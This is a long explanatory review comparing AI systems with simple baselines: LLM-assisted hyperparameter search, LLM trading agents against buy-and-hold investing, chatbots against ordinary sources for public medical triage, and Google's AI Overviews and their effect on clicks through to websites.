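Centaur, Ferreira and colleagues' hybrid, uses CMA-ES to run the search and consults a language model on about 30% of trials. On those trials, the model receives the combination CMA-ES proposes, the centre, size and shape of the distribution it samples from, the five best combinations so far and the 20 most recent trials. The model can replace the proposal and nearly always does. CMA-ES learns from the result whether or not the proposal was replaced.

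In one trial, CMA-ES proposed using batches of 61 examples and letting every layer of the small model use all the preceding text. The language model changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware better, and limited every layer to a short stretch of preceding text, which saves memory. The revised settings gave the best score so far in that run. CMA-ES could have found these changes only by trial and error.

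In the one run that Ferreira and colleagues break down, the language model chose 32% of the trials and produced 25% of the improvements, so its suggestions weren't individually better than the algorithm's. It seems to have helped mainly by steering the search away from bad regions, since Centaur's results varied much less between runs than those of CMA-ES alone.

With Qwen, Centaur's lead over TPE was only 0.0005, too small to mean much. The lead with Opus 4.6 was 0.0029, which is more convincing but still not statistically significant by conventional standards, with three runs of each method. Giving the language model more control didn't reliably help. When Qwen3.5-27B chose 80% of the trials, the score worsened to 0.9902, almost back to its starting value.

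In another hybrid, Sergazinov and colleagues had the agent write a menu of alternative components for each type of model, such as different ways to prepare the data, without seeing any of the datasets. TPE then searched the menu together with the usual settings. On the same four datasets, this did 1.3% better than ordinary tuning. The menu cost $10 to write and works for any number of datasets, so its cost per dataset soon becomes negligible. Across 45 datasets, the average improvement was 0.6%. One type of model, whose developers had already tuned its defaults carefully, got slightly worse on larger classification tasks.

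*A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) similarly divides the work of designing algorithms. The language model writes the structure of a program, and CMA-ES tunes the numbers in it. This generally worked better than having the language model do both.

In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch*, Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues (2026) put the agent in charge instead. Their system, Sara, lets the agent consult a Bayesian optimiser, an algorithm that predicts the scores of untested settings and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The agent can accept the optimiser's proposal, change it, or change how the optimiser searches. They report that Sara matched the best standard methods without background information, did better than a standard optimiser with hints in plain language, and clearly beat Centaur.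 This suggests that the poor results with 80% control came partly from the model and partly from how Centaur used it, because Sara's agent makes every decision but can still rely on the optimiser's predictions.

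## Trading agents against buying and holding the market

Buying the whole stock market and holding it requires almost no decisions, which makes it an even simpler baseline than a planner or a tuning algorithm. An index fund holds the shares on a published list, such as the S&P 500, which covers about 500 large American companies. It usually holds them in proportion to each company's market value. Because this requires no forecasts and little trading, the fund can charge less than 0.1% a year.

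Buying and holding the market is also hard to beat. All investors together own the whole market, so before costs they earn the market's return on average, and one investor can do better only if another does worse. An agent therefore has to act on something that prices don't already reflect, and gain enough from it to cover trading costs and model fees. Fees of $200 a year would take 2% of a $10,000 portfolio, but only 0.02% of a $1 million one.

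Wang (2026) tested a typical agent in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. At the end of every fifth trading day, a program writes a prompt with the state of the market, the agent's holdings, and recent prices and headlines for 56 large American companies. The language model replies with orders, such as putting 10% of the portfolio into one stock and selling half of another, or with an empty list to change nothing. The program fills the orders at the next day's opening prices and deducts trading costs. More elaborate agents add a memory of past trades or use several models that act as analyst, trader and risk manager.

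Most studies use a backtest, which replays past prices as though they were happening now.

### Alpha and beta

A portfolio can earn more than the market just by taking more of the market's risk. Researchers separate this from skill by fitting a straight line to a series of returns:

r_agent − r_f = α + β(r_market − r_f) + ε

Here r_f is the safe rate, such as the interest on short-term government debt. Beta (β) is the line's slope and measures how much the agent's return tends to move with the market's. Epsilon (ε) is random variation that averages zero. Alpha (α) is the part of the return that exposure to the market doesn't explain, so it is the usual measure of skill.

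Suppose the market earns 10% above the safe rate in a year, and an agent with a beta of 1.4 earns 13% above it. An investor could have matched the agent's beta by borrowing at the safe rate and putting 140% of their money into an index fund, which would have earned 1.4 × 10% = 14% above the safe rate. The agent therefore beat the market by three points but had an alpha of −1%.

The same arithmetic applies when the market falls. If the market ends 20% below the safe rate and an agent with a beta of 0.3 ends 6% below it, the agent's alpha is zero. The agent lost far less than the market, but an investor with 30% in the market and 70% in cash earning the safe rate would have had the same result.

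### Two short tests

In *STOCKBENCH*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) had 13 models trade 20 large American stocks from March to June 2025. They chose this period to fall after the models' training data ended. The baseline, which bought equal amounts of the same 20 stocks at the start and kept them, returned 0.4%. Eight of the 13 models returned more, up to 2.5%, while GPT-5 returned 0.3%. Chen, Yao and colleagues nevertheless write in the abstract that most models struggle to beat the baseline.

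These leads are small compared with the luck involved. Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, beat the baseline by an average of 1.5 points, but the standard deviation across its three runs was 1.7 points. Results also depended on the months tested. Every agent did worse than the baseline from January to April 2025, when the market fell, and better from May to August, when it rose. The simulation also left out trading costs.

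*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on live prices instead of a backtest, so no model could have seen the outcome in training. It ran four agent designs with five models each in August and September 2025. It concludes that agents consistently beat buying and holding, but its results don't support this.

| | Return from holding | Agents that did better, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
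| Tesla | +46.9% | 0 |
| BioMarin, a drug company | −6.9% | 16 |
| Bitcoin | +0.7% | 2 |
| Ethereum | +18.6% | 5 |

Agents beat buying and holding in only 23 of 80 cases. Ten of the 23 came from a design called HedgeFundAgent, which had identical results with all five models, so those ten are two results counted five times each. The other three designs beat buying and holding in 13 of 60 cases. Eleven of those 13 were on BioMarin, the only one of the four assets that fell, so an agent that never bought any shares would also have done better than a BioMarin shareholder.

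### Two decades and more stocks

*Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2026; first posted in May 2025) tested whether such wins last. It started with two published agents, FinMem and FinAgent, over a six-month period spanning 2022 and 2023 in which FinMem had reportedly done well. Running on GPT-4o mini, both agents beat buying and holding for Tesla and Amazon, whose shares fell, but neither did for Netflix and Microsoft, whose shares rose. FinMem gained 19.9% on Tesla, compared with 61.8% in its original paper.

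When the researchers extended the test to 2004–2024, Tesla was the only one of the four stocks on which the agents clearly earned more than buying and holding. They then used fixed rules to choose stocks from historical lists of the S&P 500, including companies that were later delisted. On randomly chosen stocks, holding returned 6.7% a year, FinAgent 4.5% and FinMem −0.1%.

On stocks that had recently been rising, FinAgent earned more than buying and holding did, at 14.0% a year compared with 9.9%. But its average Sharpe ratio, which divides the return above the safe rate by how much returns fluctuate, was 0.10, compared with 0.38 for holding. FinAgent's returns also fluctuated less on average than a holder's, so a few very good results probably raised its average return. Its alpha on these stocks was 6.6% a year, which would be excellent if real, but the p-value of 0.35 means luck could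 easily explain it. Neither agent had a significant alpha on any set of stocks for which Li and colleagues report one.

### Ninety-one runs in three markets

In November 2026, Wang published results for newer models in a rising market, a falling one, and one that crashed and recovered. The table gives average returns with company names and dates hidden from the models.

| | January to November 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
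|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| Equal amounts of all 56 stocks | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
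| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |

All six models lost less than the fund in 2022, mainly because they kept more than half of their money out of stocks on average. GPT-5.6 Luna had a beta of 0.29. Someone with 29% of their money in the fund and the rest in cash would have lost about 5% before interest, not much more than Luna's 3.7%. In 2020 the agents were cautious at the wrong times. They had 69% of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February, 14% at its low in March, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery.

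Wang's regression also allows for favouring small companies, growth companies or recent winners, which can raise returns without any skill at picking individual stocks. None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha. But a year of daily returns measures alpha with a standard error of about 7.2 points, so only an alpha of about 14% a year would count as significant. Detecting a true alpha of 3% a year would take about 23 years of returns.

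The average over all runs, which is more informative, was −2.3% a year (95% interval −4.7% to 0.1%), so these agents as a group had essentially no advantage, though one model might still have a small one. Wang also compared each trade with the same trade in a random stock from the same sector. The agents' trades ranked at the 54th percentile on average, compared with the 50th expected from trading without skill.

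Wang emphasises that a simple trend-following rule earned more than every model in 2026 and 2020. But the study included five simple rules, and the other four returned less than the S&P 500 fund in 2026. An investor in January couldn't have known which of the five to use. The fund is a fairer comparison because choosing it doesn't require hindsight.

Reading news didn't measurably help the agents, though it is the main thing a language model can do that an index fund can't. When Wang removed the headlines from the prompts of two models, their returns changed by −0.3 points, with a 95% interval from −3.4 to 2.7. The agents favoured companies with good earnings news, but they traded at the next opening price, after most of the market's reaction was over.

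None of the six models was among the strongest of late 2026, and each made its decisions in a single call without tools. A stronger model might do better, though some evidence suggests the improvement would not be large. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) gave several frontier models the same 416 situations from live cryptocurrency trading and found no statistically detectable difference in the quality of their decisions.

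### Look-ahead and survivorship bias

Look-ahead occurs when a backtest uses information that nobody had at the time. Careless handling of dates can cause it. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. A backtest that matches headlines to prices by date treats a headline from 4:05 p.m. as known at the market's 4 p.m. close, and the rule then seems to earn 0.32% per trade. When the backtest uses the correct times and trades at the next opening price, the rule loses 0.07% per trade.

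The other source is the model's memory. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved during 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which could be due to chance.

In *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a model that could see a Chinese stock's ticker symbol called the stock a "defensive blue-chip" and recommended buying more, although the data contained only prices and trading volumes. When the researchers hid the symbol and gave the model the same numbers, it declined to trade in all 25 attempts.

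So far, memory seems to have changed what agents buy more than what they earn. Showing Wang's agents the real names and dates raised their returns by 1.3 percentage points on average, mostly because they held more stock. The model that Zhu and colleagues studied in most detail had a median return of −2.1% with names and dates visible and −1.8% with them hidden. They also ran ten leading models over the period from January 2024 to April 2026 with names and dates hidden. Stock-picking alpha was near zero for one model and negative for the other nine.

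Survivorship bias comes from testing only on companies that did well enough to survive. Wang's 56 companies are among the largest today, so they were bound to look good in 2020. Buying equal amounts of all of them would have earned 40.1% that year, compared with 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 25.4%, which was better than the fund but much worse than buying every stock on its list. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using a baseline that held the same stocks the agents could trade.

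### Costs and luck

Trading costs favour the holder, who pays them only when buying and eventually selling. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) tested an agent running GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, by having it bet on four real-world events with realistic fees. The agent lost 2.8% of its money, while a program that traded at random lost 0.1%. The agent lost more only because it traded 25 times as many contracts (2,077 against 83). Its loss per contract was smaller, at about 5.3 cents against 6.2 cents for the random program.

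Trading costs can be much higher in practice. Barton and colleagues describe 3,505 accounts in which agents traded cryptocurrencies with users' real money for three weeks in early 2026. Each trade cost 2.3%, so buying and selling once cost about 4.5%. Only 16% of the accounts made a profit, and the median account ended with about half its starting value.

In the company's second, mostly simulated group, 15% of active accounts were in profit over a week, compared with 53% in a sample of human traders. Fees made up about a third of the second group's $217,000 loss. Barton and colleagues didn't compare either group with buying and holding, so their results don't show how much of the losses came from falling prices.

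Assumptions about costs can also change which strategy looks best. Xue (2026), in *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings*, ranked 12 strategies on simulated prices, first with every order filled instantly and then with delays and costs. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.82 in a calm market and 0.21 in a volatile one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The 0.21 figure is very uncertain because each run included only 12 decisions.

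Two runs of the same model can earn very different returns, even with identical costs. In Wang's tests, changing only the random seed changed the return by 5.2 points on average. The best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart, so one run of each isn't enough to rank most of them.

### How often papers deal with these problems

In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked what 18 studies reported about each problem. Some problems didn't apply to every study.

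| Problem | Studies it applied to | Full account | Partial account | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When information became available | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| What the model may remember | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How the researchers chose the stocks | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Choice of settings, and repeated runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |

The reviewers found no study that explained how its backtest handled companies that left the stock exchange. Of the ten studies with real prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test as long as a year. FinMem's developers chose the risk setting with the highest return in the test period itself, which makes that return a poor guide to the future.

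These omissions can matter a lot. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of another agent, TradingAgents, in which costs cut the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22. But an incomplete account doesn't show that a result is wrong. The criteria were also strict, since a full account had to cover every relevant experiment in a paper. The reviewers picked the 18 studies to represent different designs, so the counts may not be typical of the field.

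### When an agent might still be useful

An agent could still have an edge in conditions these studies barely covered. Nearly all the stocks they tested were from large companies, whose prices react to news within hours or less. Wang cites earlier research in which a GPT model's reading of headlines predicted later price movements, especially for small companies. An agent with private data or a faster news feed might also do better.

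Wang recommends using agents to carry out rules that their owners already trust. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash in uncertain or risky markets, the share it held in stocks fell by 30 percentage points on average, and its largest loss from a peak shrank by 9 percentage points. But the software around the model had already classified the market and put the label in the prompt, so a short script could follow the same rule every time without model fees.

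## Chatbots against ordinary sources for medical decisions by the public

Someone who asks a chatbot about a symptom chooses what to tell it and whether to follow its advice, whereas a trading agent places its own orders. Sandmann and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Google but entered the patients' descriptions themselves, which avoided this complication. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which members of the public asked the questions.

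### Ten scenarios and four groups

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK between August and October 2024. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios and imagined being the patient. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. The conditions behind the others ranged from a common cold to a blood clot in the lung. Every scenario included irrelevant details, so participants had to pick out the relevant ones.

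The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group used a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o, another used one running Meta's Llama 3, and a third used one running Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

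Participants answered two questions about each scenario. The first was what care they needed, with five options: looking after themselves at home, a routine doctor's appointment, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance. The three doctors who wrote the scenarios had agreed on the best option for each, and only that option counted as correct, so guessing would score 20%.

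The second question asked for every medical condition that had influenced the choice. Four other doctors had listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition from their combined list, even if the rest of the answer was wrong.

The researchers also ran a system-alone test, in which they gave each model the full text of the scenarios and the same two questions.

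| | Models alone | People using the models | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% | 47% |
| Chose the right care | 56.3% | under 44.2% | about 43% |

The control group did significantly better than each chatbot group at naming a relevant condition. In the control group, 47% named one, according to The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck*, which covered the study's preprint. Bean and colleagues report the difference as an odds ratio of 1.76 (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13). VentureBeat's *Just add humans* reported this as "76% more likely", which confuses odds with probability. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 47% corresponds to odds of 0.89. Dividing by 1.76 gives odds of 0.50 for the chatbot groups, or a probability of about 34%. The control group was therefore about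 40% more likely to name a relevant condition.

No chatbot group differed significantly from the control group in how often it chose the right care (P = 0.56, 0.68 and 0.86). All four groups together were right 43.0% of the time, and the test statistics imply that each chatbot group was within two percentage points of the control group. The trial could have missed a modest effect. With 600 responses per group, the margin of error on a difference is about 5.6 points either way, and probably a little more because most participants gave two responses. People in every group tended to choose care that wasn't urgent enough.

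People using a chatbot were thus worse at naming conditions than people using ordinary sources, and about as good at choosing care. The choice of care probably matters more to the patient, because someone who goes to hospital with a brain haemorrhage can get treatment without having guessed the diagnosis. In a public summary, Bean and colleagues write that chatbots "still make terrible doctors" and that people are better off with online searches or their own judgement. The trial supports this for naming conditions, but not for deciding where to go. It also can't show how much the ordinary sources helped, because no group had to answer without any.

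### Where the right answer got lost

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model named one while talking to a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chose the right care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

On average, the models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the full scenario and 69% of the time in conversation with users. About 34% of users' final answers contained one. The drop between the conversation and the final answer was therefore larger than the drop between the full scenario and the conversation.

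The first loss happened partly because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and the user mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. One person with the gallstones scenario didn't tell the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

Doctors deal with this by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history agreed with the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients. The paper calls the problem the "preformulation gap" and argues that tests of a medical chatbot should check whether it asks the key questions first.

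Two users told GPT-4o about the student's terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only the second mentioned that the headache came on suddenly. GPT-4o told the first to rest in a dark, quiet room and the second to go to the emergency room. "Very, very small words make very big differences," Bean told The New York Times, in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). A doctor would probably have asked the first user how the headache began. But the missing detail doesn't fully justify GPT-4o's first reply, because its reply to the second user treated the stiff neck and sensitivity to light as warning signs too.

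The chatbots also made mistakes that had little to do with what users left out. One focused on a user's mention of Saudi Arabia, which wasn't central to the scenario. Another recommended calling an incomplete American phone number and then, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number. Some users corrected a chatbot. In a conversation about kidney stones, Llama 3 misread the symptoms at first, but the user steered it back to the right answer.

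The second loss happened when users chose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. Because wrong answers carried no penalty, users who copied down every suggestion would have scored about 69%, well above the control group, without knowing which of the conditions to worry about.

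Further evidence suggests that people without medical training find it hard to judge a chatbot's answers. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians saw clear differences between the medical answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. In Bean and colleagues' trial, people who had used GPT-4o were more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models for medical purposes, although they had done no better. Users' satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether a medical chatbot helps them.

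The scoring probably exaggerates how much better the models were than their users at naming conditions, because a model that gives a long list has more chances of a match than a person who names one or two. Comparing their choices of care is fairer, since models and users both had to pick one of five options. That gap averaged at least 12 points, but it wasn't statistically significant for Llama 3.

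BJGP Life's *AI in primary care*, a commentary for general practitioners, describes the breakdown as a failure of communication and "not simply a failure of knowledge". This fits the results for naming conditions well but those for choosing care less well, because the models chose the wrong care in 44% of cases even when they had the whole scenario. Users who passed on every detail and followed the advice exactly would have been wrong just as often, though still about 13 percentage points less often than the control group.

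### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers can test a medical chatbot much more cheaply without recruiting participants. Bean and colleagues tested whether either of two common ways of doing this would have predicted their results.

They first gave the models 236 questions about the same conditions as their scenarios, taken from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models mostly scored above 60%, roughly the pass mark for people. But a model's exam score on a condition was largely unrelated to its users' score on the matching scenario. In several cases, the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Some of the exam scores are imprecise, since there were only six questions on tinnitus and ten on brain haemorrhage. This alone would weaken any correlation, but it can't explain gaps of 60 points across several scenarios.

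*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) argues that such gaps come from unstated assumptions that separate a benchmark from real use, rather than from badly designed benchmarks. For example, an exam question contains all the facts needed to answer it, so a chatbot developer who relies on exam scores assumes that users will supply those facts too.

The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o. They told it to play a patient with no medical knowledge, describe the symptoms in simple language and answer the two questions with a chatbot's help. These simulated patients chose the right care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the scores of real users.

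Simulated patients were also a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. If the simulated patients did ten points better on one scenario than another, real users did only two to three points better at choosing care, and no better at naming conditions. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the simulated patients chose the right care either every time or never, while real people's answers varied much more. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites several studies that found that language models playing users write predictable, cooperative and well-organised messages, which is a likely reason for the mismatch.

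Even the simulated patients named a relevant condition much less often than the models did alone. Some of the loss therefore seems to come from passing the information through a conversation rather than from human carelessness.

### What might be different for real patients and newer models

The participants weren't ill but worked from written scenarios. A scenario makes the task easier by listing all the symptoms, which a sick person has to notice. But a sick person has more reason to describe them carefully than someone earning £2.25 for the study, and can answer a follow-up question that the scenario doesn't cover. It is hard to tell which effect is larger. The scenarios also covered mostly common conditions, which people may recognise or find easily with a search engine. Bean and colleagues acknowledge that results might differ for rare conditions.

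A more serious limitation is that all three models date from 2024 and are now far behind the best current models. The Decoder also points out that the researchers used the models without the background instructions that a product like ChatGPT adds, and tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. An OpenAI spokesperson replied to the study that current versions of ChatGPT are significantly better at answering health questions and make fewer errors in potentially urgent situations, according to the company's internal data (Crooks and Liars, 2026).

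This reply addresses only part of the problem. Better answers should help people choose care, which the 2024 models often got wrong even when given the full scenario. But they would do little for users who leave out a symptom or ignore the right suggestion, unless newer models also ask better questions and explain more clearly which possibility matters most. Newer models may well do this, but a company's data on the quality of its model's answers can't show whether people make better decisions.

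Products made for health questions can also give poor advice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to help people decide how urgently to see a clinician. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tested it on 60 cases written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. The test had no human participants and didn't compare ChatGPT Health with a search engine, so it doesn't show whether the product would leave its users worse off than ordinary sources would.

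Symptom checkers, an older kind of software, may have an advantage here because they typically take the user through a structured questionnaire, so the user doesn't have to know which details are important. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* (Kopka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which people chose a level of care before and after using either a symptom checker or a language model. Their accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with the symptom checker but didn't change with the language model.

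But the researchers had picked a symptom checker that performs well, and many don't. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviews 19 studies, in which symptom checkers' accuracy at choosing the right level of care ranged from 11.5% to 90.0%. Language models tested alone ranged from 57.8% to 76.0%, and laypeople from 47.3% to 62.4%. Someone who picks a symptom checker at random could easily do worse than they would with a chatbot or with no help at all.

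A hybrid might combine the strengths of both. Marecka, Nowicka and colleagues (2026) describe one from their employer, Infermedica, in *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent*. A language model handles the conversation, and the statistical program behind the company's older questionnaire does the medical reasoning.

Google has tested a different way of giving a chatbot more structure, using an agent that helps people prepare for a doctor's appointment. The agent gathers the patient's background, then writes a summary and a list of questions for the doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) randomly assigned 802 American adults to this agent or to a plain chatbot running on the same model. Clinicians judged 67.2% of the agent's completed sessions to be comprehensive preparation, compared with 50.6%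 for the plain chatbot. Among users who answered a survey, 73.8% of those assigned to the agent felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of those assigned to the plain chatbot.

Since the two systems shared a model, the improvement must have come from the structure around it. This supports the idea that chatbots can do better by managing the conversation themselves. However, preparing for an appointment is easier and safer than deciding whether to make one. Both groups also used AI, so the study doesn't show whether the agent is better than a search engine and a sheet of paper. Another Google study, in which a chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients at one hospital, had no comparison group, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026).

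A much larger trial in China comes closest to repeating Bean and colleagues' British comparison. Its registry record, on Syfrah (2025), describes 6,360 participants who each read one of 48 short cases and guessed the diagnosis and the right level of care. They then used either a search engine or a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to look for information, and answered again. Comparing the two sets of answers can show how much each tool helped, which wasn't possible in the British trial.

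The trial ended in July 2025, but the record contains no results. The researchers exclude anyone who finished in under three minutes with the search engine or under six minutes with DeepSeek. If people who rush also make more mistakes, the longer minimum for DeepSeek could make it look better than it is.

The ordinary sources have also changed since Bean and colleagues collected their data. AI summaries were still uncommon in search results then, and many people in the control group read pages written by the National Health Service. Search engines now have AI built in, so a new trial could find a smaller difference between the groups even if chatbots hadn't improved.

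## Web search with and without AI answers

Google began putting AI-written summaries above its search results in 2024, so many people now get the old tool and the new one on the same page. Usage figures can't show whether the summaries help, because people see them without asking. Experiments in 2026 found that the summaries greatly reduce how often people click through to websites but hardly change how people rate their searches. Lost clicks matter more in web search than in a search of a company's own documents, because many websites depend on visitors for their income.

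### Links, summaries and conversations

A traditional results page is a list of links, each with a short extract. The user picks a link, reads the page and decides whether to trust it.

Google's AI Overviews do some of this reading for the user. Google's search system finds relevant pages, and a language model writes a summary with links to its sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) likens this to retrieval-augmented generation rather than to a chatbot answering from memory. The ordinary links still appear below the summary. Google says it shows a summary when it is confident in the quality of the answer and AI adds something to what people already get from search.

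AI Mode replaces the list of results with a conversation in which Google's Gemini model answers the user's question and any follow-ups. According to Digiday, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that queries in AI Mode are two to three times as long as traditional searches. Stacked Marketer's *AI is rewriting your search results* (2026) reported in August that on some searches the AI summary now expands into AI Mode by default.

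### Hiding the summaries

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the design Google used in January and February 2026. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Chrome on a desktop computer and Google as their main search engine. Each person installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks.

The extension randomly assigned people to three groups. The first used Google as normal. For the second, the extension removed every AI summary and moved the links up to fill the space. It sent the third group to AI Mode for every search. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so their answers in the final survey are unlikely to reflect what they thought the researchers wanted to hear.

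| | Ordinary Google | Google without summaries | AI Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 396 | 374 | 295 |
| Clicks per search, where Google offered a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 | – |
| Clicks per search, where it offered none | 0.63 | 0.66 | – |
| Clicks per search, all searches | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Searches without a click, all searches | 60% | 50% | 70% |
| Average ratings out of 5 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 4.0 to 4.1 | 2.9 to 3.2 |

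The clicks in the table are organic clicks, which exclude advertisements. The figures come from the April draft, in which summaries reduced organic clicks by 38% and increased searches without a click by 33%. Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June and put these effects at 39.8% and 34.5%. The 33% and 34.5% are relative increases. In the April draft, the share of searches without a click rose from 54% to 72%, or 18 percentage points.

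On searches where Google offered no summary, the extension changed nothing and the first two groups clicked about equally often, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference on other searches. Nearly all of the effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where people clicked 0.32 times per search with the summary and 0.60 times without it. When the summary was lower down, the figures were 0.68 and 0.69. But Google chooses the position, and it may put summaries lower on searches where people would have clicked anyway.

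The 40% reduction applies only to the searches for which Google offered a summary, about 42% of the total. Across all searches, clicks were about 19% lower with summaries than without them, which is a better estimate of how much traffic websites lost overall. The loss will grow if Google shows summaries more often. People with summaries didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more, and they clicked on advertisements about as often as people without them.

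A second team, Stephanie Wang, Gleason and colleagues, published an experiment in August 2026, *AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals Without Improving User Experience*. Its title states both main findings, which match those of Agarwal and Sen. According to *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026), a study of how websites responded to the summaries, both experiments found that clicks fell by about 40%. Because two teams found the same thing, the result is less likely to have come from one team's software or choice of participants.

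### The group that got only AI Mode

People in the AI Mode group clicked even less, although Agarwal and Sen counted each conversation as one search, which should have raised the number of clicks per search. In *Studie*, Dobler (2026) describes a field trial in which people who used only AI Mode for a week clicked through to websites 18.8 percentage points less often.

Many people in Agarwal and Sen's AI Mode group dropped out, and some installed other extensions to get the ordinary results back. Those who stayed gave much lower ratings than the other groups, and the average would probably have been lower still if everyone had stayed. But these people had to use AI Mode even to find a website they already knew, so their ratings don't measure how satisfied people are when they choose AI Mode for a complicated question.

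### What satisfaction ratings miss

At the end of the two weeks, participants rated their overall satisfaction with Google, the quality of the information and how easy it was to find. Ratings on all three were almost identical with or without summaries, so removing the summaries didn't make search noticeably worse for most people.

This doesn't show that summaries have no value. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026), an opinion piece about the experiment, overclaims in its subtitle that AI Overviews "Give Users Nothing". Agarwal acknowledged in an interview with Seufert, *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, that people may have gained a little convenience and forgotten it by the end of the two weeks. The survey can evidently detect a large change, since ratings fell sharply in the AI Mode group. But about 320 people in each of the other two groups answered it.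 If their ratings had a standard deviation of one point, the margin of error on the difference between those groups would be about 0.15 points, so the survey could easily have missed a small improvement.

Summaries may save too little time to affect a rating. Over the two weeks, people without summaries made about 7.6 more clicks on searches where Google would have shown one. If each click took 30 seconds, they spent just under four extra minutes, which few people would remember in a survey. Over a year, that would be about an hour and a half, a small but real benefit. The benefit could be smaller, because reading a summary also takes time, and some of the extra clicks may have led to something more useful than the summary.

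Ratings are an even worse measure of correctness, because someone who believes a wrong answer may still be satisfied. People who used chatbots for medical scenarios recommended them despite doing no better than the control group. Clicks don't measure correctness either, since a person who doesn't click may have found the right answer, accepted a wrong one or given up. Researchers could compare searches with and without the summaries by giving people questions with known answers, randomly showing or hiding the summaries, and measuring accuracy and time.

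Two weeks may also be too short for habits to change. After the main experiment, Agarwal and Sen swapped the first two groups, and clicks again rose by a similar amount when the summaries were hidden. So the effect appears quickly, but the swap doesn't show what happens over several months. Sen suggested to Seufert that people might learn to scroll past the summaries, which would restore some clicks, or might move on to something like AI Mode, which would reduce clicks further.

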